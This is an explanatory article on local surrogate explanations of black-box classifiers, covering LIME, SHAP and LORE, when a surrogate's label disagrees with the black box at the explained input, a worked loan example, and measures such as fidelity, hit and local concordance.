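# When a surrogate model disagrees with the black box it explains: invalid local explanations and their repair

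## Surrogate explanations and the condition for their validity

A surrogate explanation uses a simple model to explain a decision made by another machine-learning model, called the black box. The black box is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes such as "approve" and "refuse", whose workings people cannot see or cannot follow. The simple model, called the surrogate, learns to reproduce the black box's outputs and is simple enough for people to read instead. Much of the interest in the technique comes from lending, medicine and criminal justice, where a classifier's decision can greatly affect someone who cannot look inside it.

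A surrogate that imitates the black box well on average can still label the input being explained differently. The explanation then supports a decision the black box did not make.

In *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) define a black box as a predictor whose internals observers either do not know or cannot interpret. Examples include neural networks and hard-coded expert systems that nobody can interpret any more. They assume only that they can query the predictor as often as necessary. Here b denotes the black box and b(x) the label it assigns to an input x. The label to be explained is b(x) even when it is wrong, for example when a bank's classifier refuses a loan to an applicant who would have repaid it.

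The surrogate, g, is usually one of a few model types. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists decision trees, rule lists and sparse linear models (linear models that use only a few features). Whoever builds g runs b on a set of inputs and trains g on the labels b outputs. This training does not use the true outcomes, so g is a model of b and only indirectly a model of borrowers or patients.

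### Global and local surrogates

A global surrogate is one simple model for all inputs. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) describes an early example, TREPAN, which queries a trained neural network and grows a decision tree from the answers. A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input's features until the input reaches a leaf, which carries a label. Ordinary tree-learning programs run short of data near the bottom of the tree, but TREPAN can always get more by querying the network. In the experiments, it used at least 1,000 examples to choose each test. Craven and Shavlik also limited the tree to 15 tests to keep it readable.

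Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, did something similar for a random forest (a classifier that pools the votes of many trees) that predicted diabetes risk from 384 features. They wanted a single tree that mirrors the forest so that a data scientist could check that tree instead of checking a separate explanation for each patient's prediction.

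But can a tree of 15 questions follow every bend in a large network's behaviour? Usually not, and this is the case for going local. A local surrogate is a new model fitted around each input that needs an explanation. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, set out the recipe that such methods share:

1. Sample or generate inputs in the neighbourhood of x.
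2. Ask the black box for their labels.
3. Optionally, weight each one by its closeness to x.
4. Fit a simple model to the result.

Shrinking the region makes the black box easier to imitate, since a boundary that curves across the whole input space may be nearly straight close to x. It can also change the explanation. In one experiment, Poyiadzi and colleagues drew 2,000 points from a circle around a single input, fitted a linear classifier to a neural network's labels for those points, and repeated this with smaller and smaller circles. The fit improved at first and then levelled off. Meanwhile, the weight on the first feature went from positive to negative, so the broadest surrogate and the narrower ones implied opposite effects for that feature. A local surrogate fits better but describes only a small part of the black box's behaviour, and the next input needs another one.

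### LIME's objective

The best-known local method is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. "Model-agnostic" means that it works on any black box. With b for the black box, LIME chooses its explanation of x as

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(b, g, πₓ) + Ω(g).

G is the family of simple models allowed as explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues mostly use linear ones. The term πₓ measures closeness to x, L measures how badly g imitates b among inputs close to x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. Because L and Ω are added together, a more complicated g is preferred only if it imitates b better by enough to offset the increase in Ω.

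LIME describes x to the surrogate through components that a person can recognise, such as the presence or absence of each word in a text. It makes new samples by switching some of these components off. Each sample therefore exists in two forms, z′ for the surrogate (a list of ones and zeros) and z for the black box (the text with words missing). The error term is

L(b, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (b(z) − g(z′))²,

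where the sum runs over all the samples. In this formula b(z) is normally the probability that the black box gives to a class. A label follows from it by a cut-off, typically one half when there are two classes.

The closeness weight is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. A sample identical to x gets weight 1, one at distance σ gets about 0.37, and one at 2σ gets about 0.02, so faraway samples have little effect on the fit. Ribeiro and colleagues set the penalty Ω to infinity if g uses more than K features and to zero otherwise. Finding the exact minimum under that limit is impractical, so LIME picks K features with Lasso, a regression method that pushes weak weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares.

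The formula penalizes the total error of g around x. The error at x itself is at most one term among many (Ribeiro and colleagues mention 5,000 samples for a typical run), so the objective does not require g to match b at x.

### Three kinds of explanation

What does a person actually get from a surrogate? That depends on the type of model, and there are three common products.

An attribution gives each feature a number for its contribution to the output. It comes most naturally from a linear surrogate, g(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₘxₘ, where the weight wᵢ is the change in output per unit of feature i. Some methods report the weights themselves and others multiply them by the feature values. *Explanations Go Linear* (Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Alice, a 25-year-old with an income of 15,000 and a high level of education whose loan application the black box rejects.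 Her attribution is 0.8 for income, 0.5 for education and −0.2 for age, so income contributes most to the rejection and age counts slightly against it.

A rule states conditions that are enough for the decision. In a decision tree, it is the path the input takes from the root to a leaf. Guidotti and colleagues give the example of a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 whose loan application is denied. The path gives the rule "if age is at most 25, the job is clerk and income is at most 900, deny."

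A counterfactual states what would have to change to reverse the decision. The clerk's tree has four paths that end in the opposite decision, and LORE, the method of Guidotti and colleagues, counts how many conditions the clerk fails on each. On two of the paths, the clerk fails two conditions, an age above 25 and one other. On each of the remaining two, the clerk fails only one condition, either an income above 900 or a job in the category "other". LORE keeps these two paths because they have the fewest failed conditions, and it can turn them into concrete cases, such as the same clerk with an income just over 900.

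A linear surrogate also yields counterfactuals. In *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021) look for the closest point to x at which g equals one half, the boundary between the classes. To reach it, they add (½ − g(x)) · w / ‖w‖² to x, which moves x along the weight vector w. In their example, the black box gives a fictional 49-year-old smoker a heart risk of 0.81. The counterfactual from the linear explanation changes three features, including systolic blood pressure, which falls from 235 to 125.5. When Amparore and colleagues gave the altered patient to the black box, it returned about 0.49, just under the boundary.

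Reading an explanation off a surrogate does not include that last check. After training, the weights, paths and boundary all belong to g. Whether they are relevant to b's decision depends on how well g imitates b, which can be assessed in two quite different ways.

### Fidelity and agreement at one input

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate reproduces the black box over a set of inputs. For labels, Bastani and colleagues write it as the average agreement on a test set of n inputs:

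fidelity = (1/n) · Σ 1[g(x) = b(x)],

where the bracket counts 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they do not. Local fidelity is the same idea applied to a set of inputs around x.

Fidelity measures how often a surrogate agrees with the black box. It is easy to confuse with accuracy, which compares a model's labels with the truth. On the heart-disease data in Craven and Shavlik, the neural network was right about 84.5% of the test patients and the surrogate tree about 81.8%, while the tree agreed with the network on 94.1%. Across their four data sets, fidelity ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%.

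These figures are respectable, but they are averages. A tree with a fidelity of 94.1% disagrees with its network on about one patient in 17. Someone who wants an explanation of one decision cares about agreement at that input, x. Guidotti and colleagues call this the "hit", which is 1 if g(x) = b(x) and 0 otherwise.

Amparore and colleagues use a graded version, local concordance, equal to max(0, 1 − |b(x) − g(x)|) when both models output a score. It can mislead if the question is whether the two models assign the same label. Suppose the black box b gives an applicant a 0.55 chance of approval and the surrogate g gives 0.45. Concordance is high, at 0.9, but with a cut-off of 0.5 the black box approves the applicant and the surrogate refuses. Scores of 0.95 and 0.55 have a concordance of only 0.6 but lead to the same label.

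Piaggesi and colleagues turn agreement at one input into a condition on explanations. In ILLUME, their explanation method, an explanation of b(x) is valid if and only if

g(x) = b(x).

ILLUME's surrogate works on a transformed version of x, so its formula has the transformed input on the left, but the comparison is the same. When the condition fails, ILLUME instead uses the explanation of a nearby input that has the same black-box label as x and on which the surrogate and the black box agree.

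The "only if" half of the condition is hard to dispute. Someone who asks why the black box approved a loan wants the reasons for the approval, and a surrogate that predicts a refusal can't provide them. The "if" half is more lenient, since a surrogate could reach the same label as the black box in a different way. Validity here is therefore best treated as a minimum requirement that an explanation must meet before its other merits are considered.

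It is sometimes possible to build a surrogate that meets the condition everywhere. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* credits Vidal and Schiffer with a way to compile any random forest or boosted ensemble of trees into a single tree with identical outputs. That tree is the smallest possible, but it may still be too large to read. The method also requires access to the ensemble's own trees, which someone who can only query the model does not have.

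An explanation is invalid in this sense when the surrogate disagrees with the black box about the label. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) illustrates a different problem, in which LIME and KernelSHAP (a method that divides a prediction among the features by a rule from game theory) give conflicting explanations of the same prediction.

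### A loan example

A small invented example makes the condition easy to check by hand. Loan applicants have an income and a debt, which are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 10. The black box approves a loan if income is at least 5 or debt is at most 1. Suppose the person who has to explain the decisions can see only the applications and their labels, not the rule.

As a surrogate, take the best decision tree with a single question. It approves if income is at least 5 and refuses otherwise. Moving the threshold in either direction loses agreement, and a question about debt alone does far worse, with at most 55% agreement. The applicants fall into three groups:

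| Applicants | Share of all | Black box | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income at least 5 | 50% | approve | approve |
| Income below 5, debt at most 1 | 5% | approve | refuse |
| Income below 5, debt above 1 | 45% | refuse | refuse |

The surrogate agrees with the black box on 95% of applicants, so its fidelity is 95%. The black box approves 55% of applicants and both models approve 50%, so the surrogate matches 90.9% of the black box's approvals. The surrogate rejects every applicant with an income below 5 whom the black box approves.

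Dana belongs to that last group, with an income of 4 and a debt of 0.5. The black box approves the application because the debt is low. The surrogate does not use debt and refuses any application with an income below 5, so its rule cannot explain Dana's approval.

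## Why a surrogate that is right on most inputs is wrong on some

The surrogate in the loan example predicts a refusal for Dana because it is limited to one question, and her approval depends on a second. Other surrogates fail because, for example, their training samples came from the wrong region or their score falls just on the wrong side of the cut-off. More training data fixes some of these failures but not others.

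### A class of models that is too simple

Let G be the family of models from which the surrogate comes, such as all decision trees with one question. If no member of G reproduces b, the smallest share of inputs on which a surrogate from G can disagree with b,

min over g in G of P(g(x) ≠ b(x)),

is above zero. For one-question trees in the loan example it is 5%. Someone could label a million more applicants and refit the tree, and it would settle on the same question about income. A second question solves the problem. Applicants with an income below 5 go on to a question about whether their debt is at most 1, and the tree then equals the black box, Dana included.

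A linear surrogate does no better. The refused applicants fill a rectangle in the plane of income and debt, and the straight line that best separates them from everyone else is again income = 5, so the surrogate still disagrees with the black box on 5% of inputs.

*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) proposes a score for how closely a linear surrogate can match a neural network that predicts numbers. The score is R², the share of the variance in the network's outputs that the surrogate accounts for. Some surrogates with high scores still predicted the true outcomes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. The small share of variance that a surrogate misses can therefore include whatever made the network better than a simple model.

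### Small groups in a large average

If some disagreement is unavoidable, the training objective determines where it falls. Fidelity is an average, so a surrogate can score well by fitting large groups and mislabelling a small one. In the loan example, fidelity is 100% among applicants with a debt above 1 and 50% among the rest. Overall fidelity is still 95% because the low-debt applicants are a tenth of the total.

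The modeller could give Dana's group more weight, but the group would need more than nine times its current weight before a question about debt replaced the one about income. The new surrogate would then mislabel the 45% of applicants who earn at least 5 and owe more than 1.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, looked for such gaps in data on incomes, bar exams, intensive-care patients and reoffending, with groups defined by sex or race. Fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21% below the average. Balancing the groups in the surrogate's training data, or adaptively reweighting the data, narrowed the gaps in some settings but did not eliminate them. If the gaps are partly due to the surrogate's limited capacity, this result is expected, because reweighting would mostly shift errors from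 some inputs to others.

Gaps in explanation quality between groups seem to be worse for complex black boxes. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) reports significant gaps in 56% of 36 combinations of explanation method, model and data set. Differences in fidelity were more often significant for neural networks than for logistic regression. In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) simulated data in which a feature affected the outcome differently in two groups. The gap in explanation quality grew with that difference, especially when the black box was a neural network. This is probably because the network can learn each group's pattern, while a simple surrogate has to compromise between them.

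### A neighbourhood that misses the local boundary

A local surrogate only has to approximate the black box near x, so groups far from x should not distort it, provided its training samples reflect the black box's behaviour near x. On tabular data, LIME draws samples from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the whole data set, then weights them by closeness to x.

Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) argue in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* that this procedure lets features that matter everywhere hide features that matter only near x. They trained a random forest on the half-moons data, a standard test set in which two classes form interlocking crescents, and ran LIME on three inputs in different places. The forest's boundary ran in a different direction near each input, but LIME's three lines had similar slopes and followed the overall divide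 between the crescents. For one input, LIME's line sloped up although the nearest part of the forest's boundary sloped down.

They also measured local fidelity on test points drawn uniformly from a ball around x. For these inputs, LIME's fidelity was worse in small balls than in large ones, which is the reverse of what a local method should deliver. Their remedy is to find the boundary first:

1. Generate points in a growing sphere around x until one of them has a different black-box label.
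2. Draw training samples uniformly from a second sphere, centred on that point.
3. Label the samples with the black box and fit the surrogate to them.

The training set then contains both classes, whereas samples drawn close to x might all belong to one class. Laugel and colleagues compared this method with LIME and with a version of LIME whose closeness weights they narrowed for each data set. The black boxes were again random forests, and the test balls had a radius of 5% of the largest distance from x to any data point.

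| Data set | LIME | LIME, narrower weights | Sampling at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

The scores are AUC values, which measure how well a surrogate ranks inputs. An AUC of 1 means the surrogate scores every input in one black-box class above every input in the other, and random scoring would give about 0.5. Except on the half-moons data, narrowing the weights changed the AUC little and moving the samples changed it a lot.

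Even so, the method does not guarantee agreement at x. A surrogate can rank inputs perfectly and still have its cut-off in the wrong place. And if x lies outside the second sphere, the surrogate has to extrapolate to the input it is supposed to explain. Poyiadzi and colleagues add that the right size for the sphere is unclear, and that one boundary point may not be enough to capture the boundary around x. There is also no consensus on what "local" means. When they compared the samples that six local methods generate for the same input and neural network, they found them in very different places.

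### Locality, fidelity and complexity

Poyiadzi and colleagues describe a trade-off between a surrogate's complexity, its fidelity to the black box and its coverage, meaning the size of the region it describes. In one toy example, a tree with seven leaves covering the whole input space matched the black box on 92% of points. A closer match requires a bigger tree or a smaller region. They measured the trade-off on a diabetes data set, using logistic regression as the surrogate and gradually relaxing its Lasso penalty. As they shrank the region, fidelity generally rose, and under the stricter penalties the surrogate tended to use fewer features.

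*S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) shows that a smaller width σ does not always improve a LIME explanation. Reducing σ from 0.75 to 0.1 for a random forest trained on wine data made every weight in the explanation zero. This happens because LIME generates its samples without regard to σ and only weights them afterwards. In LIME's on-off description of an input, the closest sample to x has one component switched off. If that counts as a distance of 1, the sample's weight at σ = 0.1 is e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so only x itself affects the fit. The best surrogate is then a constant equal to b(x), which meets the condition for validity because it agrees with the black box at x, but gives no reasons for the output.

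Gaudel and colleagues propose s-LIME, an alternative to LIME that draws samples whose distance from x is comparable to σ and weights them all equally. With images, it darkens segments slightly instead of blacking them out. As σ shrinks, the surrogate's weights approach the gradient of b at x, the rate at which the output changes with each feature. Gaudel and colleagues chose the best σ for each method and compared the R² of the surrogates. For a neural network trained on the Compas data about reoffending, s-LIME reached 0.79 and LIME 0.31. For a deep network that classified the light curves of stars, the figures were 0.87 and 0.44.

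Decision trees and random forests gained little or nothing. Their outputs change in steps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and a very local explanation usually gives every feature zero weight. The method also does not work for text, because it needs inputs that can vary continuously. The best width σ depends on the input, and ranged from 0.0001 to 0.02 across three inputs to the deep network.

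Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, prove that no choice of neighbourhood can make up for a class of surrogates that is too simple. They assume that the surrogate and the black box have the same kinds of input and output. They also assume that the average loss over a neighbourhood is zero only if the two models match throughout it. The distance from b to the class G is the worst error of the best surrogate:

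d(b, G) = min over g in G of the largest loss between b and g on any input.

For any surrogate from G whose error stays below some small ε in one neighbourhood, the theorem guarantees another neighbourhood in which its largest error is at least d(b, G). The proof uses an input on which the surrogate does badly and constructs a neighbourhood that contains it. In the loan example, if a wrong label counts as a loss of 1, d(b, G) is 1 for one-question trees and 0 for two-question trees. When d(b, G) is 0, the lower bound is trivial and one surrogate can be right everywhere.

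The "no free lunch" result does not specify where the surrogate fails. The failure may be far from x, so the result does not rule out a simple surrogate that is right at the input being explained. In practice, a surrogate's quality depends on where one tests it. Han and colleagues tested how well different methods identified unimportant features for a network that predicted life expectancy. LIME and KernelSHAP did best when the test replaced features with zero, while methods based on gradients at or near the input did best when it added random noise.

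*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025) counts an explanation as informative only if it narrows down what the black box could be. By that standard, many popular explanations are uninformative when the black box may be any function from a rich class. An explanation that agrees with the black box at x may therefore reveal little about it.

### Feature limits and bins

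LIME's limit of K features is a deliberate restriction on the surrogate's capacity. Suppose a black box adds 0.06 to an applicant's approval score for each of ten components present. An applicant with all ten scores 0.6 and gets the loan. With K = 6, LIME drops four components. If each component is present in half the samples, independently of the others, and all samples have equal weight, the best fit gives 0.06 to each of the six components it keeps and replaces the other four with their average contribution, 4 × 0.03 = 0.12. The surrogate then scores this applicant 0.36 + 0.12 = 0.48, a refusal. With K = 10, the score would be exactly 0.6.

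Tabular LIME also simplifies the features. By default it divides each feature into four bins at the quartiles of the data, and the surrogate receives only a one or a zero for whether a sample falls in the same bin as x. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives formulas for the surrogate that LIME approaches as the number of samples grows, assuming only that b is bounded and that there is no penalty Ω. Apart from sampling noise, all inputs in the same box (the same bin on every feature) get the same surrogate and the same score. If the black box's label changes inside a box, some of the inputs there must be disputed.

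This happens to Dana. With many applicants, the quartiles of income and debt fall at 2.5, 5 and 7.5, so Dana's box covers incomes from 2.5 to 5 and debts from 0 to 2.5. The black box approves the 40% of applicants in the box who owe at most 1 and refuses the rest. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the formulas of Garreau and von Luxburg give everyone in the box a score of about 0.24 at LIME's default settings, so LIME refuses Dana too. Across all applicants, LIME disagrees with the black box on the same 5% as the one-question tree, even though it uses both features and fits a surrogate for each box.

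Finer bins can fix this. With ten bins per feature, the edges fall at 1 and 5, Dana's score rises to about 0.58 and the disagreements disappear. But each explanation then covers a narrower range and needs a larger sample, since the number of samples that guarantees a given precision in their theorem grows steeply with the number of bins.

### Scores near the cut-off

Two close scores can fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, like the 0.55 and 0.45 in the example of local concordance. The labels can differ only if the surrogate's error is at least as large as the black box's distance from the cut-off:

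|b(x) − g(x)| ≥ |b(x) − ½|.

If the surrogate's error never exceeds 0.05, the two models can disagree only where the black-box score is between 0.45 and 0.55. Disagreements are therefore concentrated near the boundary when errors are of similar size everywhere. But when a surrogate misses a whole region, disagreements can also occur far from the boundary. Even if the black box gave Dana a score of 0.99, a surrogate that leaves out debt would still disagree with it.

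Because of the cut-off, a better numerical fit can also produce more disputes. Suppose b gives half of the inputs 0.52 and the other half 0.95. One surrogate outputs 0.48 and 0.95, and a second outputs 0.60 and 0.80. The second has about 18 times the mean squared error but gets every label right, while the first gets half of them wrong. Recent work on more flexible local surrogates still measures fidelity by numerical fit, which doesn't show how many labels are wrong. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) uses the root-mean-square error over 50,000 samples, and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses R².

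### Sampling noise and the limits of more data

Most local surrogates depend on a random sample, so a second run on the same input gives a slightly different surrogate. The survey *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists this randomness as one of three demonstrated sources of uncertainty in LIME. For each neighbourhood size, Poyiadzi and colleagues fitted 500 surrogates for the same input, each to a different draw of 200 points. Both the weights and the fidelity varied across surrogates.

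A small sample can also miss a region entirely. If someone trains a two-question tree on 20 random applicants, there is a 36% chance that none of them belongs to Dana's group, in which case the sample provides no reason to include a question about debt. With 100 applicants, the chance is 0.6%.

It helps to split the surrogate's error at x into two parts. Let gₙ be the surrogate fitted to n samples and g∞ the one that unlimited samples would give. Then

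b(x) − gₙ(x) = [b(x) − g∞(x)] + [g∞(x) − gₙ(x)].

More samples shrink the second bracket, which contains the noise and the accidental gaps. They don't shrink the first, which contains the errors caused by a surrogate class that is too simple, an average that neglects small groups, a limit on features, and bins that are too coarse. The first bracket also contains the error from a badly placed neighbourhood, and removing that error requires sampling from a different region. The cut-off turns any remaining error near the boundary into a wrong label, but adds no error of its own.

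*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) calculates the first bracket for Tabular LIME in a case that should be easy. The black box is linear, with coefficients a₁ to a_d, the samples come from a normal distribution with the same spread for every feature, and there is no penalty Ω. As n grows, the weights approach fixed values, with a random error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Each fixed value is proportional to the black box's coefficient for that feature, so LIME tends to find the features that matter. But the factor depends on the width of the neighbourhood and can be zero. In one experiment, reducing the width from 1 to 0.53 removed one of the black box's two features from the explanation.

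The surrogate's score at x does not approach b(x). It approaches b(m), where m is the average, weighted by closeness, of the samples that fall in the same box as x. The error that remains, b(x) − b(m), is

Σ aⱼ(xⱼ − mⱼ),

which is zero only if x sits at m or the terms happen to cancel. A linear surrogate on the original features would have had no error here, so the bins are entirely to blame. In 100 runs with 10,000 samples each, the errors clustered around the non-zero value that the theory predicts.

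More samples can make a surrogate more likely to give the wrong label. Suppose the black box approves an applicant and the surrogate's score approaches 0.49 as the sample grows. If the score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02 at 500 samples, about 31% of runs will score above 0.5 and agree with the black box by chance. At 50,000 samples, the standard deviation is about 0.002, and almost every run will give the wrong label.

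## How disagreement is measured and how common it is

You can check whether a surrogate agrees with the black box on one input by comparing their labels. Many evaluations instead compare scores or average over a neighbourhood, and the results can look good even when the two models label that input differently.

### Measures at one input

The simplest measure is LORE's hit, which is 1 if the surrogate and the black box give the explained input the same label and 0 otherwise. LORE builds a new surrogate for each input, so each hit value tests a different surrogate. The average hit over many inputs is the share with a valid explanation, and the remaining inputs are disputed points. For a global surrogate, the average hit over a test set is its fidelity.

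*PointExplainer* (Wang, Nõmm et al., 2025) uses the same test and calls it "category alignment". Its black box takes a spiral drawn on a tablet and outputs the share of the drawing's overlapping segments that look like the work of a person with Parkinson's disease. The surrogate divides the drawing into 11 stretches and estimates how much each contributes to that output. The two models are aligned if their outputs fall on the same side of 0.5. The paper also reports the gap between the outputs, |b(x) − g(x)|.

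Local concordance, max(0, 1 − |b(x) − g(x)|), is the same gap turned into a score where higher is better. It comes from LEAF, the evaluation framework of Amparore and colleagues. Three pairs of scores show how it differs from the hit:

| Black-box score | Surrogate score | Hit | Gap | Local concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 1.95 | 1 | 1.05 | 0 |

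The pair with the highest concordance is the only one with opposite labels. In the last row, the linear surrogate's output is above 1, which can happen because its formula doesn't cap the output, and concordance is zero even though the labels match.

With two classes and a cut-off of 0.5, the surrogate and the black box are certain to assign the same label only if concordance is above 1 − |b(x) − ½|, where b(x) is the black-box score. This bound is 0.55 for a score of 0.95 but 0.99 for a score of 0.51, so no single threshold works for every input. If both scores lie between 0 and 1, a concordance below 0.5 guarantees opposite labels, because two scores on the same side of the cut-off are never more than 0.5 apart.

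Sevillano-García, Luengo-Martín and Herrera (2022), in *REVEL Framework to Measure Local Linear Explanations for Black-Box Models*, have other objections to LEAF's formula. A gap of 1.05 and a gap of 5 both score zero, so a zero does not single out the worst case. The formula also compares one number with another, whereas a classifier with many classes outputs a list of probabilities. They replace it with

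1 − ‖b(x) − g(x)‖ / C,

where b(x) and g(x) are now the full lists of probabilities, ‖·‖ is a distance between lists, and C is the largest distance that two such lists can have. They also convert the linear surrogate's output into probabilities, which keeps the result between 0 and 1.

This makes the measure tidier but no better at showing whether the two models choose the same class, which is what the hit records. In the two-class example with scores of 0.51 and 0.49, the lists are (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51). If the distance is the sum of the absolute differences, it equals 0.04, C is 2, and the concordance is again 0.98. With three classes, if the black box outputs (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) and the surrogate outputs (0.35, 0.40, 0.25), they choose different classes despite a concordance of 0.95. If the outputs are instead (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.50, 0.25, 0.25), concordance is only 0.52,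 although both models choose the first class.

Sevillano-García and colleagues would not see this as a fault. They use the pair 0.51 and 0.49 to argue against counting matching labels, because the surrogate's output is almost identical to the black box's. That is a fair point about how well the surrogate imitates the black box. But a lender has to approve or refuse the loan, and the applicant wants that decision explained.

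The two kinds of measure can also rank surrogates differently on real data. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, participants had traced a spiral that kept disappearing from the screen. A decision tree had a smaller mean gap from the black box than linear regression did, 0.018 against 0.021. But the tree matched the black box's label on only 94.2% of the drawings (65 of 69), while linear regression matched it on 98.6% (68 of 69). On another data set, linear regression had a mean gap of 0.12, several times larger, and still matched 98% of labels. A difference of three drawings is too small to show that trees are worse surrogates for this task, but it does show that a smaller gap does not guarantee fewer wrong labels.

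Wang and colleagues train each surrogate on 200 altered copies of a drawing and leave out the original, so these are proper tests of agreement at the explained input. Only one surrogate, XGBoost, matched every label on all three of their data sets, and it is an ensemble of many trees that would usually count as a black box itself.

### Averages over a neighbourhood

Local fidelity asks how well g imitates b around x. LEAF measures it with the F1 score. If "approve" is the class of interest,

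F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of neighbours that both models approve, FP the number that only the surrogate approves, and FN the number that only the black box approves.

Dana, from the loan example, has an income of 4 and a debt of 0.5. If her neighbourhood is all applicants with an income between 2 and 6 and a debt of at most 2.5, both models approve 25% of them, only the black box approves 30%, and neither approves the other 45%. F1 is therefore 0.5 / 0.8, or about 0.63. If the neighbourhood grows to include every applicant, F1 rises to 0.95, but the surrogate still refuses Dana.

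A surrogate could have a perfect F1 and still mislabel x, because x is not among the neighbours, which LEAF samples by adding random noise to x, as LIME does. Amparore and colleagues point out that this choice of neighbourhood favours LIME, which fits its surrogate to samples of the same kind.

REVEL, the framework of Sevillano-García and colleagues, replaces F1 with its own concordance measure, averaged over the neighbours, partly because most neighbours have the same label as x, which leaves few examples of the other class. The new measure does not depend on a cut-off, but it is still an average over inputs other than x.

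Conversely, a surrogate can fit well at x but poorly around it. Amparore and colleagues studied a random forest that predicts from personality traits whether someone is a frequent caffeine consumer. For one person, the forest's score was 0.72. They explained it with LIME and with KernelSHAP, the model-agnostic version of SHAP, and kept four of the ten features. SHAP's local concordance was 0.949, but its local fidelity was only 0.375. LIME had a lower concordance, 0.78, but a higher fidelity, 0.762.

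REVEL's experiments show a similar pattern in images. Sevillano-García and colleagues trained a neural network on each of four data sets of photographs, clothing and handwritten characters, then divided each image into square patches that served as the surrogate's features. LIME's concordance, meaning its agreement with the network at the image itself, fell as its neighbourhood widened. SHAP's concordance was about as high as that of LIME with narrower neighbourhoods, but its local fidelity was lower than that of LIME with a medium-width neighbourhood.

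Increasing the number of queries to the black box from 100 to 800 made LIME's explanations more consistent from run to run but hardly changed concordance. Dividing the picture into more patches raised concordance. This fits the distinction between sampling noise and lasting error, since more queries reduce only the noise, while more patches give the surrogate more weights to fit.

### Explanations with fewer features

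Amparore and colleagues calculate concordance after cutting the explanation down to the K features that the user will see. This matters most for SHAP. SHAP starts from a base value φ₀, the output when the method ignores all feature values, and gives each of the F features a contribution, so that

b(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_F.

In theory, the full explanation therefore agrees exactly with the black box. An explanation that shows only the K largest contributions differs from the black box's score by the sum of the omitted ones. For example, suppose the base value is 0.40 and five features contribute 0.15, −0.09, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03. The black box's score is then 0.58, which is an approval.

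| Features kept | Score | Label | Local concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.58 | approve | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.55 | approve | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.51 | approve | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.46 | refuse | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.55 | approve | 0.97 |

The explanation supports a refusal when it shows two features but an approval again when it shows only one, so a shorter explanation is not always a worse match. A display could avoid the problem by adding a line for "all other features", which restores the total without showing what makes up the remainder.

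LEAF's main experiments used four data sets and six types of classifier. The table gives the percentage of unseen cases that each classifier got right. The support vector machine can learn curved boundaries between classes, and the neural network has a single hidden layer of 100 neurons.

| Data set | Features | Linear | Logistic | Random forest | Nearest neighbours | Neural network | Support vector machine |
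|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug consumption | 10 | 58.3 | 58.8 | 78.8 | 82.8 | 90.4 | 92.5 |
| Heart risk | 15 | 66.5 | 67.0 | 74.0 | 83.2 | 86.5 | 89.2 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 97.9 | 62.9 |
| Arrhythmia | 279 | 63.5 | 74.6 | 83.8 | 68.4 | 76.5 | 50.0 |

For each combination, Amparore and colleagues took 100 test inputs and explained each one 50 times with LIME and with SHAP. On the drug data, SHAP's concordance fell for every classifier as they kept fewer features. LIME's concordance was low for nearest neighbours, the neural network and the support vector machine even when they kept many features. Those were the three most accurate classifiers on these data, so LIME did worst on the black boxes that someone would have most reason to use. (The support vector machine's failures on the arrhythmia and breast-cancer data make it a less interesting black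 box there.)

SHAP lost much of its advantage on the other three data sets. Its exact calculation requires 2^F combinations for F features, which is 1,024 for the drug data but 32,768 for heart risk and over a billion for breast cancer. The standard software therefore samples the combinations once there are more than about 11 features. Amparore and colleagues found that with sampling, the explanations became unstable and their concordance was limited. Leaving features out of the explanations probably contributed too, since a short explanation for an arrhythmia patient omits nearly all of the 279 features.

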